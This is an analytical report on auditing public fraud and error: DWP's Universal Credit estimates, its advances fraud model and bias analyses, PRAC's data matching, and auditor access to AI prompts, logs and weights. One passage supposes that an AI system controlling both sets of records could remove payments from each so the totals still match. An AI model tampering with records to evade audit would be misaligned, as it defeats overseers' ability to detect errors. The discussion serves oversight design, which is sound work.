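Changes in method probably account for about 0.2 percentage points of the fall in the Universal Credit rate, because the department's revisions would have lowered the 2024-25 figure by roughly £140 million. Most of the fall appears to be real. The department has a stake in the result, since it aims to reduce a broader measure of overpayments to 2.8% by 2028-29. In a statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister cited the lower Universal Credit rate as evidence of the government's commitment to reducing fraud.

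Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General, qualified his opinion on the regularity of the 2025-26 accounts because of these errors. It was the 38th consecutive year with such a qualification. The qualification excluded the State Pension, where the department estimated overpayments of 0.2% and underpayments of 0.3%.

His staff test cases from the department's sample, including how reviewers classified them, rather than simply copying the department's estimate into the audit. In 2022-23, for example, they looked at the case of a claimant who had not declared a divorce settlement of around £90,000, which the department classified as fraud. In another case, a claimant had been ill and had not reported a small rise in a pension, which the department classified as claimant error.

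For 2024-25, the auditors tested whether the department had correctly separated official errors from "unfulfilled eligibility", where people receive too little because of their own mistakes. They disagreed with some of the decisions but judged that the effect on the total was not material. Davies has also objected since 2018-19 that when claimants misreport income from another benefit, the department may call it claimant error even though its own records show what they receive. The department overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 because it failed to take such income into account.

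Auditors can also challenge definitions. The department took unfulfilled eligibility out of its fraud and error statistics in 2023-24 and asked Davies to drop it from his audit qualification. He refused until he had seen more legal evidence, then removed £3.7 billion from the qualification the following year.

These checks do test the department's analysis, but only on cases in its own sample. The NAO's reports do not describe auditors interviewing a separate sample of claimants. If a claimant hid income from the department's reviewer, an auditor rechecking the file would probably miss it too.

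Davies may rely more on the department's account of its controls in future. He normally treats errors above 1% of spending as material, but he now thinks the department cannot feasibly reduce errors below that level under the current benefits system, and he is considering a higher threshold. His decision will depend partly on whether the department's controls are cost-effective. Officials have given the auditors a written assessment of the controls over Universal Credit, and the auditors plan to examine the evidence behind it.

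### The model for Universal Credit advances

New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, which the department recovers from later payments. In 2024-25, it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Since 2021-22, it has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests.

The model, trained on past requests and their outcomes, estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. The department refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. It also refers some randomly chosen requests. It does not show employees the risk score or tell them that the model made the referral.

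Advances are outside the main fraud and error estimate because they are not benefit payments. The NAO's annual checks on sampled claims therefore do not test the fraud model. The department separately estimates that fraud and error on Universal Credit advances cost between £20 million and £90 million in 2025-26.

The NAO first described the department's bias testing in its 2023 report. The department had checked its models for differences by age, gender and pregnancy before using them. The results were largely inconclusive, but some models appeared to select older claimants too often. The department said this was because fraudsters often claim to be over 25 to get a higher benefit rate. It told the auditors that it repeated the analysis every week and had found no further statistically significant disparities.

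The NAO reviewed the department's governance documents to describe how the model worked. It did not report running the model or re-deciding any of the referred requests. It found that the department's tests were weakened because many claimants had not answered optional questions about their characteristics and the department had not yet moved all the relevant data to its analysis system. The NAO recommended that the department regularly publish summaries of its bias assessments.

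The National Audit Office (NAO) had more information than it published. In July 2023, someone requested this information, including the fairness results, under the Freedom of Information Act. The NAO refused the following month in its reply, *DWP use of AI to prevent fraud* (2023), because the department had supplied the material in confidence. It argued that releasing the material would make agencies less willing to share information, and added that agencies already "regularly challenge the extent of the NAO's access rights".

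The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2024) again relayed the department's conclusions. By then the department had assessed the model's fairness, but it would not publish the results in case fraudsters learned how the model worked. It said the results gave no cause for concern when considered alongside its safeguards. In October 2025, the press notes to another NAO report, *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, directed readers to the department's own analysis. The NAO's July 2026 report on the accounts does not discuss the model.

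### What the fairness analyses found

Before the summer of 2024, the department told Parliament that screening of its models had found no "areas of concern", according to an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department still had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

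A disparity does not prove that a model is unfair, because fraud may be more common among requests from one group. But Parliament needed the figures to judge that explanation. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department agreed to publish its analysis, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

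The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers advance requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people from different groups and how often staff then refused the advance. A figure of 2 means a referral or refusal was twice as likely as in the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
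|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

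People aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 is less important than the result for those aged 55 to 65. If the model referred 100 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and staff refused 50 of them, then at the published ratios it would refer 280 of every 1,000 from people aged 55 to 65, and staff would refuse 81. Staff would approve the other 199 requests from the older group after a check, compared with 50 from the younger group.

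The real rates are not public, but this kind of unnecessary check must be at least 2.8 times as common in the older group. The department's 2023 explanation does not fit these figures, because both groups are over 25.

The department treated a result as good if the two ratios moved in the same direction. It counted the result for couples as good because the model referred them less often and staff refused them less often. But referred couples were only about a quarter as likely to be refused as referred single claimants, which suggests that the model was much worse at identifying fraud among couples. On the same assumed rates, the model would refer 83 of every 1,000 couples and staff would approve 73 of those requests, so couples would face more unnecessary checks than single claimants.

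The department's test may make the result for non-UK nationals look worse than it is. Staff refused about the same share of referred requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals, so the model was apparently about as accurate for both groups. Even so, legitimate non-UK claimants were more than twice as likely to face a check.

The department accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for some age groups and for non-UK nationals, and decided to retrain it. The department could not test for differences by race, sex or disability, as the law defines them, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional questions.

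All these comparisons treat a referral as correct if staff refused the advance. If staff wrongly refused more requests from one group, the model would look more accurate for that group. In an independent test, auditors would need to use the original evidence to decide a random sample of requests, including some that the model had not referred. The NAO could probably ask for the records under its statutory right to documents.

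### The department's defence

The department's main defence is that a person always makes the final decision. The evidence suggests this safeguard has some effect. Staff refused far smaller shares of the referred requests from older people and couples, so they were not simply agreeing with the model. Hiding the risk score and mixing in random requests probably helps.

But staff can only decide the requests that reach them. When an employee correctly approves a 60-year-old's advance, the applicant has still gone through an unnecessary check, and the employee can't see that the model refers too many people of that age.

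The department also argues that the checks do little harm. The median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and staff approved, while requests that no fraud control had flagged usually went through on the same day. This is good evidence that most people did not wait long. However, the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and someone who asks for an advance may have no money for food or rent. The figure also excludes people whom staff wrongly refused, though they can apply again.

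Another argument is that the model works. The department calculated that high-risk referrals were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. It said the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the ratio could hardly exceed two, even if no low-risk request were fraudulent. The department may have weighted the results or taken the same percentage of each type. An auditor with the individual results could quickly find out how the figure was produced.

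The model's direct savings are small. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports a saving of £4.4 million since the model's introduction, which it dates to 2022. The full benefit may be larger, because the model could also deter some fraud, and the department credits it with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. But a small saving makes large disparities harder to justify.

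The Department for Work and Pensions withheld its fraud model's design, training data and scale of use from its public transparency record, *DWP*, published in December 2025. Fraudsters might exploit some of these details, but auditors could examine them in confidence, so withholding them from the public is easier to defend than withholding them from auditors.

One outside body has done so to some extent. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK after Brexit, visited the department and saw classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026), the IMA accepted that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and took no further action. This does not rule out a disparity, because other details of a claim may be closely related to nationality. The IMA also relied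 on the department's own fairness assessment and an NAO report, so its decision was less independent than it might appear.

In July 2026, the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about its assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September.

### If AI reviewed the sample as well

The fraud and error estimate is useful because reviewers can disagree with the officials who paid a claim. The reviewers work in a separate team and collect new evidence. But they also use some of the same records and rules, so even human reviewers can make the same errors as those officials.

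From 1978 to 2010, parents who claimed Child Benefit should automatically have received a credit that reduced the number of working years they needed for a full State Pension. Some parents' National Insurance records, which the department uses to calculate pensions, lacked this credit. A reviewer who compared such a parent's pension with the record would have found that they matched, even though the record was incomplete.

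The department and the tax authority tried to correct these records in 2010-11. But the department began to find new errors when it contacted pensioners for its 2021-22 estimate, for the first time since 2005-06. By 2023, it estimated that it had underpaid 210,000 people, mostly women, by about £1.3 billion. That sum was very uncertain, partly because the tax authority had deleted the older Child Benefit records that could have identified everyone affected.

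In another set of cases, officials underpaid an estimated 165,000 married, widowed or older pensioners over several decades. The department learned of the problem in 2020, after media reports. The errors affected roughly 1% of pensioners, so a random sample of 1,500 would normally include about 15 affected people. Sample size alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the department took so long to notice. Either reviewers did not recognise the errors, or they found a few and nobody saw the pattern.

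Shared errors could be much more common if AI systems both decided the claims and reviewed the sample. Suppose an AI system pays 100,000 claims and overpays 5,000 of them. In 3,000 cases, the claimant hid some income. In the other 2,000, the claimant told the truth but the system misread a rule about workplace pensions.

A second AI system, built on the same model, then reviews a random sample of 4,000 claims, which contains about 200 overpayments. If it detects all the hidden income but misreads the pension rule in the same way, it will report 120 overpayments and miss 80. The agency will publish an error rate of 3%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point, when the true rate is 5%. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but leave the estimate at 3%.

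Interviews would not solve this. The second system might find the hidden income by talking to claimants and reading their bank statements, but claimants who declared their pensions honestly would only confirm what the agency already knew.

Every error the second system missed is an official error. The agency would therefore report that it had made none, and might take this as proof that AI was more accurate than the staff it had replaced. The real department's official errors came to £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2025-26.

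The NAO's rechecks would then matter much more, because they might be the only point where a person decided a claim afresh. The auditors would have to work from the claimant's evidence, not from the AI reviewer's summary. They would also need to check enough claims, because if they rechecked only 50 from the sample, there would be about a 36% chance of finding none of the 80 missed errors among them. Using another developer's AI system might help, but both systems could misread the same ambiguous guidance.

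The advances model could develop a similar problem. The department feeds the results of staff reviews back into the model and uses staff decisions to measure whether its referrals were correct. The 2025 analysis could show that the model performed poorly for older claimants because staff approved so many of the requests it had flagged. An AI reviewer with the same bias against older claimants would refuse more of those requests. The model would then look more accurate and fairer, and the next version would be trained on those refusals.

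## The US pandemic fraud analytics center and auditors' technical capacity

Reviewers who rely on the same records as the officials they check can miss the same errors. Comparing those records with another organisation's is more likely to reveal those errors. US inspectors general have built the Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence for this kind of work, and it holds and combines data from many agencies.

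### How the center works

In March 2020, Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of inspectors general, to oversee emergency spending that eventually exceeded $5 trillion. PRAC runs the analytics center and lets individual inspectors general and law enforcement agencies use its data and analysts. PRAC's executive director told a Senate committee that PRAC had 19 member inspectors general, 28 federal employees and a team of contractors, and cost about $18.5 million a year (Dieffenbach, 2026, *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach*). It held more than a billion records from over 60 public, non-public and commercial sources.

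An inspector general normally sees only one agency's records. If a gang applies to five agencies under five names but gives the same bank account, each inspector general sees one ordinary application. An analyst at the center can find all five by searching for the account number. An earlier *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (January 2026) describes a real case in which a PRAC investigation linked more than 450 applications from over 100 applicants in 24 states.

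PRAC holds each dataset under an agreement that sets privacy and security conditions. The pandemic relief law lets PRAC store sensitive law enforcement data and conduct criminal investigations.

### The January 2023 alert

The center's best-known early work concerned two loan programmes at the Small Business Administration (SBA): the Paycheck Protection Program and COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans. In 2020, the SBA relied heavily on applicants to certify that they were eligible, because it wanted to pay them quickly. PRAC's *Some Applicants Used Potentially Stolen or Invalid SSNs to Receive Federal Funds* (2023) describes a check that the SBA could have made before paying:

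1. Analysts searched more than 33 million loan applications for suspicious Social Security numbers. They picked out 2.7 million that looked invalid or that the Social Security Administration might not have issued before June 2011.
2. They asked the Social Security Administration whether each number was valid, whether the applicant's name and date of birth matched its records, and whether the holder had died.
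3. It reported that 221,427 numbers had failed, either because it had never issued them or because the name or date of birth didn't match.
4. The analysts found that applicants using 69,323 of those numbers had received $5.4 billion between April 2020 and October 2022.

These 69,323 numbers appeared on more than 99,000 applications, which PRAC said "warrant further scrutiny".

Only about 8% of the 2.7 million numbers failed the check. The analysts' rules had therefore produced a very broad list of suspects, and most of the narrowing came from the Social Security Administration's answers. The June 2011 rule, for example, would flag a recent immigrant with a new, valid number.

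### Why a flag is not proof

PRAC's *Improved Sharing of Death Records*, a May 2023 follow-up, acknowledges that a mismatch does not prove that a payment was improper or fraudulent. A genuine borrower might use a nickname or mistype a digit, and the analysts later found records with the first name and surname swapped.

The follow-up also shows that a flag can be misleading. The Social Security Administration had identified 20,404 numbers in the selection as belonging to people who had died, but it did not give their dates of death. PRAC therefore asked the Treasury's Do Not Pay service, which agencies use to check whether someone is eligible for a payment, and received dates for 15,307 of the numbers.

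Applicants using 5,640 of those numbers had received $374 million. Most of the holders were alive when they applied and when the SBA paid them, so an auditor who relied on that total would have overstated lending to dead people. Only 305 of the numbers appeared on applications filed or paid after the holder's death. Payments under those 305 numbers, including payments on earlier applications, totaled $38 million. That total includes $14 million for people who applied while alive but died before the payment, which PRAC considered potentially improper but not necessarily fraudulent.

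The checks also miss some fraud. A thief who knows a victim's number, full name and date of birth will pass all three, because a match shows only that the details belong to a real person, not that this person filed the application.

### The 2025 estimates

In June 2025, PRAC's *Pre-Award Vetting Using Data Analytics Could Have Prevented Over $79 Billion* gave a much larger estimate, of about $79 billion. It covered pandemic unemployment benefits as well as the two loan programmes, but this explains only a small part of the increase. The estimate for the loans alone was about $70 billion, 13 times the figure in the 2023 alert.

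Most of the difference probably comes from how the analysts chose the records. In 2023 they looked for numbers that seemed suspicious in themselves. A stolen number is usually real, so it may not look suspicious until someone compares it with the name. In 2025 they took a random sample of 662,000 records from 67.5 million funded applications. The Social Security Administration checked the whole sample in less than a week and found problems with 23,854 records, or 3.6%.

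| Result of the check | Records | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Number never issued | 2,130 | 9% |
| Wrong name | 18,931 | 79% |
| Wrong date of birth | 2,783 | 12% |
| Other | 10 | Under 0.1% |

Innocent mistakes are also most likely in names. If half the name mismatches were harmless and involved typical sums, the estimate would fall to roughly $50 billion. PRAC could not calculate the real share of false alarms, partly because the Social Security Administration, whose software did the matching, keeps its matching rules secret for security reasons.

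PRAC put the total between $79.41 billion and $79.54 billion, which is implausibly precise. The analysts calculated this range by repeatedly drawing as many records as the full population contained, although the Social Security Administration had checked only about one in 100 of those records. This makes the sampling error look several times smaller than it is. The correct range would still be fairly narrow, but it would not account for false alarms or for thieves who had all the right details.

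Missing data probably made the estimate too low. The SBA had not required a date of birth for Paycheck Protection loans, and 87% of the programme's sampled records lacked one. About 5% of the records without a date of birth failed the check, compared with 7% of those with one.

Dieffenbach also described a comparison of records from two benefit programmes. In more than 40,000 cases, involving over $860 million in loans, someone had reported a much higher income to the SBA than to the housing department, which helps low-income tenants with rent. The mismatch does not show which income was false. The applicant might have inflated it to get a bigger loan or understated it to get housing, or a thief might have used a tenant's identity. To find out, investigators would need tax returns, bank statements or an interview.

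### Why matching works

These comparisons are useful because the two agencies keep separate records for different purposes. The Social Security Administration had issued most of the numbers long before anyone applied for a pandemic loan. It did not decide who received the loans, and a borrower who lied to the SBA could not also change the Social Security record.

Suppose a benefits agency and a tax authority each record the dates of birth of the same 100,000 people, and each gets 1,000 of them wrong. If the errors are independent, only about ten people would have a wrong date in both sets of records, and those two dates would usually differ. Comparing the records would therefore find nearly all of the roughly 1,990 people with at least one wrong date. Auditors could then request those people's birth certificates to determine which dates were wrong, which the comparison alone would not show.

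Now suppose that both agencies use the same AI system to read birth certificates, and that it misreads 800 of them in the same way for both. Each agency still has 1,000 wrong dates, but 800 of those dates are the same at both, so the comparison finds only about 400 people. The auditors would see far fewer mismatches than before and might conclude that the data had improved.

Matching also fails if the same operator runs both sets of records and deliberately changes both. In the earlier payments example, the bank's list exposed the 20 deletions only because the official could not change it. A company or AI system that controlled both lists could remove the payments from each, and the totals would still match.

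Two agencies can share a data center or cloud supplier without losing this protection if the supplier only stores the records and cannot alter them unnoticed. The protection depends mainly on whether the same person or system can create or change both records, and whether one record is a copy of the other. In many Indian states, for example, an auditor who compared taxpayers' returns with tax officers' records would be comparing two systems from the same company.

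Death records show that data sources are often only partly independent. The Social Security Administration's full death file includes reports from state registries, so a death that a state failed to register could be missing from both sets of records. The Treasury service also used other sources, including obituaries, probate records and defence department data. For 191 of the 15,307 numbers, its sources gave different dates of death. Most of the differences PRAC examined were 30 days or less, which PRAC considered too small to matter. But such differences are useful evidence that the sources did not simply copy each other.

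The center could weaken this protection, because once analysts have copied many agencies' records into one database, an error or an intruder there could affect both sides of a comparison. The Social Security check avoided this risk because PRAC asked for answers and left the official records where they were. This was also better for privacy, although PRAC could not examine the records behind a surprising answer.

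### From finding fraud to preventing it

PRAC has also used its data to choose cases for investigation. By early 2026 it had supported more than 1,200 pandemic investigations with over 24,000 subjects, and Dieffenbach credited it with helping to recover more than $500 million. A model that scored pension plans' applications for government aid led to $262 million in recoveries, which may be about half of the total. The recoveries are many times the center's annual cost but small compared with the $79 billion estimate, which is why Dieffenbach wants agencies to check applications before paying.

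The center has built an AI tool for this, the Fraud Prevention Engine, which can review about 20,000 applications per second. Analysts trained it on around five million disaster loan applications. It combines fixed rules, such as a check for invalid Social Security numbers, with machine-learning models that look for unusual applications or patterns from known frauds. In February 2026 it was still a proof of concept that PRAC hoped to use with agencies. A tool trained on pandemic loans might be much worse at spotting fraud in shipbuilding contracts, and PRAC plans to adjust it for each programme.

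The tool could also compromise the auditors' independence. If an agency paid every application that PRAC's software cleared, the software would in effect be one of the agency's controls. Inspectors general who later audited the payments would be judging their own committee's work. They could reduce the conflict by having a separate team investigate a random sample of the cleared applications.

### The center's extension and its uncertain future

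PRAC was due to close at the end of September 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Fraud-fighting oversight committee gets a life extension in Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'* (2025). That July, Congress passed a law that extended PRAC to September 30, 2034 and provided $88 million. The law also expanded PRAC's oversight to programmes the law itself funded, mostly in defence, homeland security and agriculture. PRAC's *Report to Congress* (2026), on the six months to March 2026, confirms the new end date and scope. At $18.5 million a year, the $88 million would last less than five of the nine extra years.

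Money that Congress has approved may still arrive late. The Trump administration blocked funding for the council of inspectors general, which includes PRAC, for more than a month in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (2026). In January 2026, Dieffenbach asked Congress to have funds released automatically to PRAC and the council.

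The House of Representatives went further on June 10, 2026, when it passed the *Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act* (2026) by 240 votes to 181. The bill, which also needs the Senate's approval, would create a permanent inspector general for fraud at the Treasury and move PRAC into the new office. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, said it would give inspectors general a permanent, government-wide analytics service. Robert Westbrooks, a former head of PRAC, also wants a central store of data with clear legal authority to share it with states, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Sessions introduces bill to set up a new Treasury fraud watchdog* (2026).

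Most House Democrats opposed the bill. James Walkinshaw argued that it would further weaken the council of inspectors general, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, warned that it would in effect create "a master database on all Americans". The privacy concern is serious, because officials could use the same data that helps analysts link fraudsters to track anyone else.

Making the center permanent would help it keep skilled staff. But the bill would replace a committee of 19 inspectors general with a single inspector general. The president could presumably dismiss that person, so a president who wanted to control the center would have to replace only one official.

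The executive branch also plans to combine data. In August 2026, the Justice Department announced a National Fraud Detection Center to find and prosecute fraud across programmes, according to Program Integrity Alliance's *Insights*. The center may catch many fraudsters, but it answers to the administration and cannot replace an auditor that can also investigate the agencies.

### Staff, money and AI at GAO and the NAO

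GAO and the NAO are much larger than PRAC, but they must also cover a wide range of other work. The GAO figures below come from its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* and from its acting head's testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown 2026). The UK figures come from the NAO's latest annual report.

| | GAO | NAO |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,556 in fiscal 2025 (full-time equivalents) | About 1,100 |
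| Annual net cost | $940 million in fiscal 2025 | £110 million in 2025-26 |
| Technical specialists | A science, technology and analytics team, set up in 2019 | Data scientists and digital specialists, though about two-thirds of all staff are accountants or trainees |
| Own use of AI | Uses some tools and is developing others | Giving tools to all staff after pilots |

The staff totals do not show how many people at either body are data scientists. Even a large technical team may have little time to test agencies' models. GAO's specialists, for example, also write reports for Congress on subjects such as gene editing and quantum technology.

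GAO is getting smaller. Congress gave it $812 million in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, while pay and other costs rose. For 2027, Brown asked for $860 million, an increase of 5.9%. But most of that increase would replace other income GAO expects to lose, so its total budget would grow by less than 1%. Even if Congress granted the full request, GAO would have 3,210 staff, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

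The president's 2027 budget proposal would give inspectors general at Cabinet departments an average of 12% less than they received in 2024, according to an analysis that Nextgov/FCW cited.

Brown hopes that AI will make up for some of the lost staff by shortening audits. GAO wants to invest in more reliable networks and better analytics, and to train its staff to use AI. Gareth Davies also expects savings from new digital audit tools at the NAO.

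This would free some time for harder work, but it would not by itself let an auditor test an agency's AI. Summarising 500 contracts is a different task from finding out why a model rejected 500 claims. AI can also help with the second task, for example by writing code to rerun past cases, if auditors can tell whether the test answers their question. They would also need to check whether their own tool came from the agency's supplier and made the same mistakes as the agency's AI.

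### Is law, skill or money the tighter limit?

Legal obstacles, including auditors' difficulty in enforcing their existing rights, have been the main limit on matching records in the United States. The Social Security Administration could check 662,000 records within a week, but PRAC warned that agencies can take a long time to agree on the terms of such a check. The Social Security Administration also told PRAC that the law did not allow it to supply dates of death. PRAC's jurisdiction covers only pandemic programmes and those funded by the 2025 law, so it cannot apply its methods to every agency.

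By contrast, PRAC's annual budget is about 2% of GAO's net cost. With that money, fewer than 30 federal employees and some contractors can search a billion records. Dieffenbach's requests to Congress in January 2026 also suggest that money was not his main problem. He asked for a new name, automatic release of funds, more time to prosecute pandemic fraud and wider jurisdiction, but not for a larger budget. However, Congress had provided the $88 million only six months earlier, which weakens this evidence.

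The refusals by Homeland Security and the agencies that GAO audited over DOGE fit the same pattern. The auditors knew what they wanted to examine, and having more data scientists would not have given them access to the databases.

When auditors need to test AI models, lack of skill is likely to limit them more than lack of access. The NAO has strong rights to documents, but its reports have relayed the benefits department's own tests of its fraud model, perhaps because the sums involved are small. Still, an office made up mostly of accountants would find it hard to test models at every department. PRAC's success with names and numbers is only partly reassuring, because checking whether two dates match is much easier than checking a long chain of decisions by an AI agent.

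Money would then matter mainly because it pays for specialists. GAO could probably afford a team of PRAC's size, but under its 2027 budget request it would have to build one while losing 143 other posts. It also spends at least 95% of its resources on work that Congress requires or requests, so its leaders have little freedom to create such a team unless Congress asks for the audits.

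## Testing a benefits agency run by AI: a worked example

Suppose auditors have to examine a benefits agency in which AI systems decide one million claims a year, keep the case files and write the agency's reports. The agency has about 40 staff, who mostly manage contracts and answer complaints, and none of them could decide a claim without the software. The auditors want to find out, without relying on the agency's own account, whether it pays the right people.

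### How far US agencies use AI

Real US agencies report many uses of AI, most much more modest than the one in this example. The government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Most were still in development or on trial, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Pentagon officials reported 378 uses to GAO as of February 2026, and the examples in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, include AI agents.

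Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses "high-impact", which means those uses must meet minimum standards for managing risk. A use qualifies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action, and agencies judge this themselves. Agencies presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". An agency whose staff approved AI decisions in batches might argue that the staff's approval was the real basis.

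GAO has repeatedly found problems in these inventories. When it audited the lists for fiscal 2022, only five of 20 agencies had provided comprehensive information. Two others had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. In May 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticised the Small Business Administration for not reporting its uses consistently. That agency published its first inventory in March 2026, according to FedScoop, more than three years after Congress required agencies to publish them.

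Even the growth in 2025 is uncertain. Government Executive put it at 105% and FedScoop at nearly 70%, apparently because they used different totals for 2024. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency began including research projects.

Auditors can use an inventory to identify which systems to ask about, but the number of uses listed is a poor measure of how much an agency depends on AI. One entry might cover a tool that a dozen people use, or a model that decides a million claims.

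### GAO's framework for auditing AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out a framework for agencies that use AI and for their auditors. It has four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring), each with questions and procedures for auditors. For example, the framework calls for agencies to test each component of an AI system and then the system as a whole. Testing the whole system could show that an AI agent reads a letter correctly and queries the right database but then combines the results wrongly.

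Like the Dutch framework, GAO's is largely about how an agency controls its systems. But the experts GAO consulted also thought agencies should give outside assessors performance test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code. Agencies and suppliers can ignore this advice. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, warned in FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies* that it would be "detrimental long term" if suppliers could use intellectual property as a shield.

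GAO does not appear to have revised the framework since publishing it in 2021, before chatbots and AI agents spread through government. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which came out in August and mainly covers GAO's own use of AI, still cites the 2021 version. GAO did issue a new manual for auditing information system controls in June 2026, according to Legis1. It also plans to add checks on AI-generated data to its standard tests of data reliability. Those checks would be essential at the hypothetical agency, where AI may have written every entry in the database.

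GAO will need more specialists to do this work. In its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, it promises to assess how agencies use and oversee AI and to streamline the hiring of data scientists and AI experts (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Meanwhile, its IT unit has lost many staff.

### Are models, prompts and logs records?

To test the agency's decisions, the auditors need the model's logs and its prompts (the instructions and information it received) as well as the case files. They may also want the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

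If the agency holds this material, a US inspector general probably has a right to it. The Inspector General Act covers "other materials" as well as records, so an agency would gain little by arguing that a model is not a record. That argument would be more useful against GAO, which can sue only to obtain a record.

A separate law, the Federal Records Act, determines which records agencies must keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how it applies to AI. The guidance affects whether records still exist when auditors request them, but it does not limit auditors' access.

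| Material | Probably a federal record if | Probably not a record if |
|---|---|---|
| Model or code | The agency wrote it, paid a contractor to write it, or significantly modified a commercial product | It is an ordinary commercial product, such as ChatGPT |
| Prompts | The agency saved them in its own system and used them for official business | An employee kept them only for personal convenience |
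| Outputs | The agency saved them and used them for official business | The agency never acted on them |
| Logs of AI use | The agency captured them and used them, for example in an investigation | They merely remain in the AI system |

The prompts and outputs behind a benefit decision would probably be records, since the agency relied on them. Under the guidance, a log that the agency keeps but never uses may not be a record, in which case the agency can dispose of it without the National Archives' approval. Yet an auditor would most want to see the logs that nobody had looked at. Information that stays on a supplier's platform may not be a record either, because the agency has not necessarily "received" it.

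An agency may also destroy an "intermediary" record, which is one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The hypothetical agency could argue that an AI system's working notes on a claim are intermediary, and delete them once it has sent the decision letter. The auditors could reasonably reply that the guidance also requires agencies' policies to allow proper scrutiny by Congress and other authorised bodies, and to protect the rights of the people affected. A claimant who appeals may need those notes.

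But each agency is mainly responsible for classifying its own material. The guidance also contains little about automated decisions. The common uses it lists, such as research, summaries and first drafts, all begin with an employee asking an AI system for help. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

In the UK, the Comptroller and Auditor General has a right of access to "documents", a term that neither access law defines. A saved prompt or log is readable text and would probably qualify. Model weights are less certain to qualify because they are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, though the same is true of many computer files that auditors use. For a value-for-money study, he would also have to show that he reasonably required the weights. He could probably do so if the only way to test past decisions were to rerun them.

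### Getting them from a supplier

An agency that buys AI as a service may never hold the weights. It sends claims to the supplier's computers and gets answers back.

Under the U.S. Code, US inspectors general can subpoena the supplier for data and "any tangible thing", and model weights are plainly data. The supplier could still ask a court to narrow the demand, since a leaked copy might destroy much of the model's commercial value. GAO, by contrast, can subpoena a company's records only where a law or agreement already gives it access.

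In the UK, an auditor's right to see an AI supplier's documents depends partly on what the supplier does. A company whose model calculates payments and enters them in the ledger arguably handles a department's financial records, so the law on auditing accounts would cover the relevant documents. A company whose model only reads medical evidence probably doesn't handle financial records, so the auditor would need to show that the department controlled the documents.

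A clear contract would avoid much of this uncertainty. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government can use, has written a standard clause for AI. Its drafts show how much can depend on definitions:

- In early 2026, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treated prompts, outputs and logs as government data. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the government would also have owned any model that a supplier fine-tuned for it under the contract.
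- The June version defined government data as whatever the government submits to the model and whatever the model generates under the contract, according to another firm, Alston & Bird. It also let suppliers withhold trade secrets from the documentation they must provide, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

GSA issued the clause for new contracts at the start of October, before formal rulemaking (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

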